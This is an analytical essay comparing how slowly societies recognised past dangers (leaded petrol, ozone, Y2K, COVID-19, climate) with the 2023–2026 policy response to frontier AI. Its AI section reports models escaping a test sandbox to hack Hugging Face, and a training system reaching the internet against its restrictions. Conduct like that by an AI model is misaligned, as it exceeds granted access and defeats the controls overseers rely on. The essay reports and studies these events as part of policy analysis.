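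Lower prices also weaken the incentive to free-ride. German customers paid for much of the early learning, and people in Pakistan or Brazil can now buy cheap panels even if they don't care about the climate. According to the UN climate chief Simon Stiell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world, and solar power has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected a decade ago. Forecasters underestimated how people would respond, as Schubert would expect.

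Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause, and that half of the emissions avoided worldwide are in China. But total emissions will not fall for long until clean energy grows faster than demand, or people retire existing fossil-fuel equipment early. Governments did much more to subsidise solar power than to close coal mines, partly because subsidies offended fewer powerful interests.

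### Slow steering or failure?

Growth in total CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3 per cent in the next, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 6 billion tonnes higher, more than the United States emits from fossil fuels in a year. Policy was only part of the cause, since less deforestation and a slowing Chinese economy also contributed.

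Projected warming has fallen as well. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, existing policies pointed to roughly 3 to 3.5°C by 2100. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives the agreement a key role in the improvement. But part of the drop came from better forecasting. The estimate for current policies fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the change to new methods. Some older forecasts had also assumed more growth in fossil fuels than was ever likely. The 2026 estimate for current policies is still 2.8°C, and the estimate if countries keep their pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C.

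Governments have steered the energy system with subsidies and rules that changed which technologies people build. They have still failed to meet the 1.5°C limit they set themselves, and current policies would miss 2°C by a wide margin. The effort has not been a complete failure, because 2.8°C of warming would do less harm than 3.5°C. But reaching the goal late would undo only the harms that people can still reverse. UNEP's most favourable path back to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Even if it is, it won't bring back species that die out in the meantime or quickly rebuild a melted ice sheet.

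## Frontier AI: what warnings changed from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, but they continued to develop it. In the second half of 2026 two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed some of their models and asked for laws that would hold their rivals to similar standards. By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no such law.

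Two writers had made opposite predictions about how much warnings would achieve, and the record since 2023 is long enough to test them.

### Soares and Barnett

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that the response to COVID-19 gave little reason to expect governments to act on warnings about AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments were nowhere near a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. He thought this was a much easier problem than AI. Hardly any money was at stake in the research, and he said its support came from about half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. AI has huge commercial interests behind it, and its dangers are harder to picture.

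Soares considered two answers to this. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he admitted he didn't really understand. The other was that advisers who took such risks seriously were still junior and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy with the second answer but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Readers offered counterexamples, including Y2K, asteroid tracking and the American programme that helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One pointed out that governments can be bad at an easy task and good at a harder one, so COVID-19 was only one piece of evidence. Another said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to win a significant law, and Soares was judging after two. A defender replied that Soares's argument didn't depend on governments being useless, because he thought AI was harder than anything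 they had ever managed. They would have to do better than their best, and their handling of pandemics had fallen short of that.

One reader suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down even if policy stayed the same, a possibility Soares had not discussed. Another had set up a prediction market, which stood at 7 per cent, on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

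Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, made the hopeful prediction in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), shortly after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Barnett thought that stories about AI disaster usually assume "an inattentive humanity" which ignores the danger until the end, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no "fire alarm" for AI. He gave three reasons to expect better:

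- People think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts.
- AI will improve visibly over years, so people will see failures and can study them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

He also cited Schubert, who had argued that an AI accident would alarm people more than an oil spill does, because AI is new, poorly understood and getting more powerful every year.

Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or use a second model as a lie detector. He didn't claim that any of these methods would be foolproof. He worried more about hasty and badly designed regulation, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that may have discouraged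 useful research on computer security.

Most of the replies agreed with Barnett that people worried about AI had underrated governments. The sharpest doubt came in the essay itself, from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. When Barnett asked him which policies he still didn't expect, Habryka named any system of tests that a deceptive model could not fool. Barnett also conceded that controlling AI might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation.

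### Letters, orders and laws before July 2026

| Date | Step | Binding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | No | No pause |
| May 2023 | Statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | No | Wide publicity |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Yes, enforced by federal agencies | Developers of the largest models must report safety tests, until Donald Trump revokes the order in January 2025 |
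| 2024 | EU AI Act | Yes, with fines from the European Commission for makers of general-purpose models | Duties begin in stages, some of them late |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes, enforced by the state's attorney general | Large developers publish safety plans and report the gravest incidents |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on reviewing frontier models | No | Government sets up a voluntary review |

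The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for, as Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted seven months later. Some people who also wanted AI regulated objected to the extinction statement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) urged governments to focus on what people can study and control, such as existing systems and their immediate successors. It argued that institutions able to handle today's harms would be better prepared for new ones. It also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted superhuman systems at all.

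Biden's order came seven months after the pause letter, making it the fastest response in the table, but it was also the easiest to undo. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. So the American government recognised the problem in 2023 and then largely stopped doing so, which didn't happen with CFCs or Y2K. The European law is harder to repeal but has been slow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months.

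Trump's June 2026 order set up a framework for the federal government to review frontier models from companies that chose to take part. The government kept the framework secret, and in September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the early actions on AI policy but worried that they were at least a year behind the technology.

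### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

During a July 2026 test of how well they could attack software, OpenAI's models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it. The damage was limited, and many people called the incident a warning shot.

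No law required OpenAI to report the incident. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, but the governor signed a weaker one after OpenAI and others lobbied against the bill.

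An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and Anthropic had disclosed one of its own in April. This suggests that engineers had plenty of warnings before July, and that the response came because the breach was at another company, so OpenAI couldn't treat it as an internal matter.

On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. These steps did not prevent another incident in September, when a system in training that was supposed to have no internet access got online and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

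During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour a greater concern. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

When training resumed, OpenAI cut off live internet access. It had left a few services connected after July for purposes such as keeping logs, but when it had its own AI agents look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research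 to staff use and another before release. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor models by default during testing.

These are substantial changes, and OpenAI made the first of them within weeks. But OpenAI also enforces them, through its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so it could relax them just as quickly.

### September's calls to slow down

The argument became national in the second week of September, when an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning of possible doom and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, incident reports and checks before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

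On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the Hugging Face incident could have been far worse, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of development.
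- The United States would cooperate with China on safety but keep its limits on selling China advanced chips.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support.

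On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

So by mid-September the companies had recognized the need to act but the White House had not, although both had seen the same incident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's explanation that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, never simply a fact. By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who prefers to can call it a minor bug that engineers have since fixed.

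### The White House Accord and the line to Beijing

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia agreed to four measures:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
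- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has no penalties and no enforcer, and it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

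The accord has some value. It says that turning the four measures into law may make sense, and an auditor's role is easier to legislate once companies have auditors. Amodei thinks the accord recommends something close to his embedded evaluators. But nobody has pointed to a company that changed its practice because of it. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators before the accord, and OpenAI had already stopped training.

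The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) praises these steps in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would be much like the teleprinter link set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one country from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't make a runaway model less likely.

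### Appeals and proposals in November

International efforts have attracted signatures but created few obligations. At a meeting in Geneva in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the United States and China were moving further apart on the subject there. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

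On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot compel them to do so. Officials from all the G20 countries have endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation and advise against creating new regulators. These principles aren't binding either, but the United States and China both accepted them.

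On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

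Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. The company has moved more than 100 employees into alignment, security and related work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

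Amodei wants a law that would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and authorities could block dangerous ones. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas.

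OpenAI published a proposal the same day, in which Altman and Brockman suggested that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safeguards improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

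To measure capability, OpenAI proposed using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a passage of *N* words, then

**perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)**

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It is easy to calculate, but companies would need to use the same text and count words in the same way for their scores to be comparable. It is also a poor measure of what a model can do with tools and time to work, and those abilities led to the trouble in July.

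Neither proposal binds anyone. The delay and the 14-day wait are changes in behaviour, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout, including two new models on 9 November.

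### How fast the models are improving

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models do worse on longer tasks, and METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, although the model may finish much sooner.

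METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continues, horizons will grow about tenfold in a year.

| Interval | Growth in time horizons over that interval |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 9% |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 30% |
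| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | 46–77% |
| The UN Secretary-General's one year | Tenfold |
| The 441 days it took to write the American gain-of-function policy | Sixteenfold |

A time horizon measures ability, and danger may grow faster or more slowly than ability. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable enough to work alone. But if the danger did double every 3.6 months, and a law took two years to pass and take effect, then by the formula used for the aquifer, societies would have to recognise the danger when it was only about 1 per cent of the limit.

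AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the difference to help from AI.

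### How the predictions have fared

So far, Soares has been right about the American government. More than four months after an AI system broke into another company, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and the president had signed a page of voluntary commitments. Even the ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, his test case, came only in July 2026 and covers only one country.

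Soares was less right about the overall picture. The reader who thought laboratories might slow down without any change in policy described 2026 quite well. The event given a 7 per cent chance on the prediction market seems to have happened more than a year before the deadline. OpenAI attributes many of its new safeguards to the July incident, so their timing was not just a coincidence. This still fits Soares's broader outlook fairly well, since one of his defenders said he put more hope in companies than in governments.

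Barnett was right that AI would improve visibly and that people would see failures before a catastrophe. He also expected regulation to get stricter as models became more capable, but federal regulation loosened in 2025. The United States has no federal rule on detecting deception, but his forecast has eight years left, and a law like the one Amodei proposes could fulfill it.

The weakness of Barnett's forecast is that its deadline is unrelated to the danger. A law passed in 2034 would prove him right, but if progress continues at anything like its current rate, that law might come long after the models it was meant for.

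*Preparing for a warning shot* concludes that people should plan now for ambiguous incidents, and the think tank Chatham House gives similar advice about AI crises. The record of 2026 supports this advice, because the measures that came quickly were ones a company could order by itself, and new legislation takes much longer to write.

### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei and OpenAI want the law to set the pace of AI development, because competitors may overtake a company that slows down alone. Amodei says voluntary action won't be enough. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the country needs such a law and that states should be free to pass stricter ones. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz adds that the company encourages others to race by racing to the front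 itself to set an example.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, favours voluntary pacing. The events of 2026 give this view some support, since OpenAI stopped training within weeks while Congress did nothing. Engineers also know more about their models than legislators do, and a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect. But the companies that paused were already worried. A voluntary system can't make a company pause if it isn't worried, and outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that it is complying.

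Others think pacing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, Senator Bernie Sanders and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, favor prohibition. The argument for it is that if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, building it more slowly may only postpone disaster. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. His real disagreement with the prohibitionists is over that last point, and he says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about it.

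Many opponents of any slowdown argue that China would catch up. Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That leaves room for a six-week delay but not for a pause of several years, unless limits on chip sales hold China back or China slows down too.

Other opponents suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits and licences more easily than small ones. A law that covered only the most expensive models would reduce the problem, though it would still favour companies that already have the staff to comply. But Amodei's plan would let states impose stricter rules on Anthropic and leave it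 liable for harm it causes through carelessness, which a company seeking protection wouldn't normally request.

### What restraint requires

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, examined the problem six months before the September essay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that societies should at least build the ability to slow AI development in case the evidence shows they must. A company with a lead can use that time for safety work without falling behind. Anthropic's delay is an example, and it shows how little time a lead of a few months allows. For a longer delay, several developers would have to slow down together.

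Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about doing this within one country, where a government can require every company to prove its case before going ahead. It is harder between countries, but he thinks people are wrong to assume that the race leaves no choice. In his hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

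To see what follows, suppose that you value a surviving world led by your country at 100, one led by your rival at 40 and a shared one at 70, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for you are:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 63 | 16 |
| **You rush** | 50 | 33 |

You do better to match your rival, whether it goes slowly or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, you would do better to rush whatever your rival did. With these numbers, going slowly is the better choice if you think there is at least a 57 per cent chance that your rival will too.

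So trust and belief in the danger both matter a great deal. A leader who thought rushing carried only a 5 per cent risk of extinction would value winning the race at 95 and would rush whatever the rival did. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and Trump's "hoax" remark suggests it is real.

Countries would also need a way to check on each other. Frontier AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers, so governments can count and control the chips. Research on better algorithms is much harder to watch. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a secret data centre using the latest algorithms could train a model as capable as the treaty originally allowed with a ninth of the permitted computing power. The treaty would have to keep lowering its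 limit or find a way to slow the research as well.

An agreement that also allowed progress would be even harder to design. Someone would have to decide when a new model was safe enough, and Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do this unless countries shared some of their most valuable secrets. He also worries that such a body, or the few developers it approved, could become dangerously powerful. He still thinks even a short period of restraint is worth pursuing, provided researchers use it to learn how to make AI safe.

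## Why recognition comes late

The recognition lag in the seven cases ranged from about ten weeks for COVID-19 in Britain to about 25 years for the Year 2000 bug. The table's nuclear row covers attempts to control the bomb, not the race to build it, and its energy row covers climate change.

| | First sound warning | Recognition | Binding decision | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 1944 | November 1945 | August 1963 | Stockpiles shrink after 1986 |
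| **Gene splicing (US)** | June 1973 | July 1974 | June 1976 | Never measured |
| **Ozone layer** | June 1974 | March 1985 | September 1987 | Harmful chemicals over Antarctica peak around 2000 |
| **Year 2000 bug** | 1971 | 1996–97 | Repair programmes from 1996–97 | January 2000 |
| **COVID-19 (Britain)** | 31 December 2019 | 13 March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | Infections falling by late March 2020 |
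| **Energy** | 1979 | 1988–92 | 1997 | Slower growth in emissions after about 2015, but no lasting fall |
| **Frontier AI (US)** | 2023 at the latest | 2023, largely reversed in 2025 | October 2023, revoked January 2025; no federal law since | None so far |

Many of these dates are arguable. Scientists objected to Paul Berg's experiment in 1971, which would add two years to the first lag for gene splicing, and the voluntary pause of July 1974 worked almost like a binding decision. American regulators accepted the danger to the ozone layer in October 1976, more than eight years before governments as a group did. Bob Bemer was lobbying for four-digit years by 1960, and a scientific panel warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. The 1963 test ban didn't limit arsenals, so 1972 is an equally good date for the first binding decision on nuclear weapons. Taiwan had almost no recognition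 lag for COVID-19.

The first column is the least reliable, because a warning looks more credible once it has come true. The case studies behind the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) had the same problem, since each author had to date the first credible scientific warning. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked them to judge by the spirit of the times, not with hindsight.

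With ozone depletion, the Year 2000 bug, COVID-19 and climate change, societies took longer to recognize the problem than to decide how to respond, under most ways of dating the two stages. Nuclear weapons are the clear exception, because leaders accepted the need for control within months of Hiroshima but did not reach a binding agreement for 18 years.

### Past lags at the speed of AI

The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the ozone-hole paper, which was quick for a treaty. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 220-fold in 28 months, and 1,024-fold in the 36 months between the biologists' vote in June 1973 and the NIH guidelines.

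The longest horizon METR had reported by November 2026 was 27 hours. Multiplying that by 220 gives nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives about 14 years.

A model that can handle tasks 220 times as long isn't necessarily 220 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the model can access, how good its safeguards are and what people use it for. But if the trend continues, negotiators who worked as fast as those in 1987 would finish a treaty designed for models far weaker than the ones in use by then.

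### Leaded petrol: fifty years with an alternative at hand

A society can have the means to avoid a danger long before it recognises the danger. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted engines that compressed fuel more, which gives more power but makes ordinary petrol ignite too early, or "knock". Its chemist Thomas Midgley knew of at least two remedies, alcohol and tetraethyl lead. A *Timeline* of leaded petrol and its alternatives records that in October 1921 he demonstrated petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol to a meeting of engineers in Indiana. Tetraethyl lead promised to be much more profitable.

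Lead was known to be poisonous since Roman times. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that in 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from petrol containing a new lead additive would hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the industry about this, Thomas Midgley, who had developed the additive, replied that there was no experimental data but that he was confident the average street would be free of detectable lead. In October 1924, five workers from a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died after making the additive, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had already died at two other plants.

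The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Public health scientists wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe, and the companies wanted the scientists to prove it dangerous. The meeting was supposed to last several days and consider alternatives, but it ended in under seven hours. The delegates would have learned from an unreleased government report that some two dozen other industrial countries already used other additives, mostly alcohol.

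The manufacturer, Ethyl, suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might still poison people and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

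The best-known industry scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the lead additive used in petrol, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But those workers were in the same plant and probably breathed the same fumes. Nriagu, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes Kehoe's 1925 rule that only hard evidence of harm counted, not reasonable expectations of it. Such a rule gives a company that controls the research little reason to look for harm. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, adds that as leaded petrol became more profitable, the industry financed scientists willing to support it.

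Ignorance only partly explains the delay. A week before the conference on leaded petrol, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public. But he feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. At the conference he declared leaded petrol safe.

In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Even then, health was only one reason for phasing out leaded gasoline. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency also issued rules on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter without platinum. Companies challenged the rules all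 the way to the Supreme Court and lost.

Needleman, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reckons that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Lean (1999) reported that Britain's ban on the general sale of leaded petrol came nearly 17 years after the government first promised a phase-out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Alcohol was an imperfect substitute for lead in 1925. Midgley had said that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, far more than petrol. But in 1933 American government tests found that petrol with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, and nobody published the results. Once countries removed the lead, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly. The recognition lag, from the 1922 letter to the American rules of the early 1970s, was about 50 years, and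 most of the harm happened during it.

### Ambiguous warnings and the price of a false alarm

Most warnings are less clear than the deaths of a dozen workers, and acting on a mistaken one costs money. Suppose a chemical has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and if it is, it will eventually do $1 billion of damage. A ban costs $50 million, mostly for new equipment. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 million, so a ban is better.

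But a regulator can wait a year for a study that will settle the question. If the chemical is harmful and does $100 million of damage in that year, the total cost is $150 million, including $50 million for the later ban. The chance of this is only 10 per cent, so the expected cost of waiting is $15 million, compared with $50 million for an immediate ban. Waiting is cheaper unless the damage in that year would exceed $450 million.

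A sensible regulator will often wait, and so will act late whenever the danger turns out to be real. Waiting works when harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, but not when a year's delay allows most of the damage to happen, as it would with a fast epidemic, or makes the technology much harder to change, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

The European Environment Agency looked at how often regulators act too late and how often they take unnecessary precautions. Its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) mostly describe harms that nobody prevented in time, despite warnings. For the first volume, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none it considered suitable. According to edie, the agency named the Year 2000 bug as a possible case for later study.

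For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- the American swine flu programme of 1976, which prepared for an epidemic that never came and led to some deaths;
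- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on irradiated food;
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed were real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third, including mobile phones, was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several risks, or a precaution had reduced one risk while increasing another. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

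There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Hansen and Tickner gathered their cases largely from a few critics' books, so four out of 88 is not the share of all precautions that prove unnecessary. Their definition excludes heavy regulation of a risk that is real but tiny, which is what many critics complain about. Cambridge Network reports that critics see the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before they have proof, as a blunt instrument used against new technologies. The definition also leaves out alarms that regulators ignored, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, which persuaded many parents to refuse the vaccine and gave officials another reason to distrust alarms.

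If false alarms really are rare, that could mean regulators usually wait too long, until the evidence is overwhelming. A regulator can be right to act on dangers that each have only a 10 per cent chance of being real, even though about nine in ten of those actions will turn out to be false alarms.

### Waiting for someone else to react

People also judge danger by watching each other. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came through a wall vent. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, some students sat alone and others sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms. Among the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with the actors.

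The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, the chance that at least one of the three would report it would have been 98 per cent (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) applied the result to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, an essay that has shaped much of the later argument. He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. It is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. He predicted that no such signal would appear for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental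 abilities, until somebody had built it.

Recognition can come late for several reasons. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. People can also explain away an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked, as some did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts' forecasts can also be very unstable. In one survey, AI researchers estimated that machines would be able to do every job in 121 years, but when asked about every task, they estimated 44 years.

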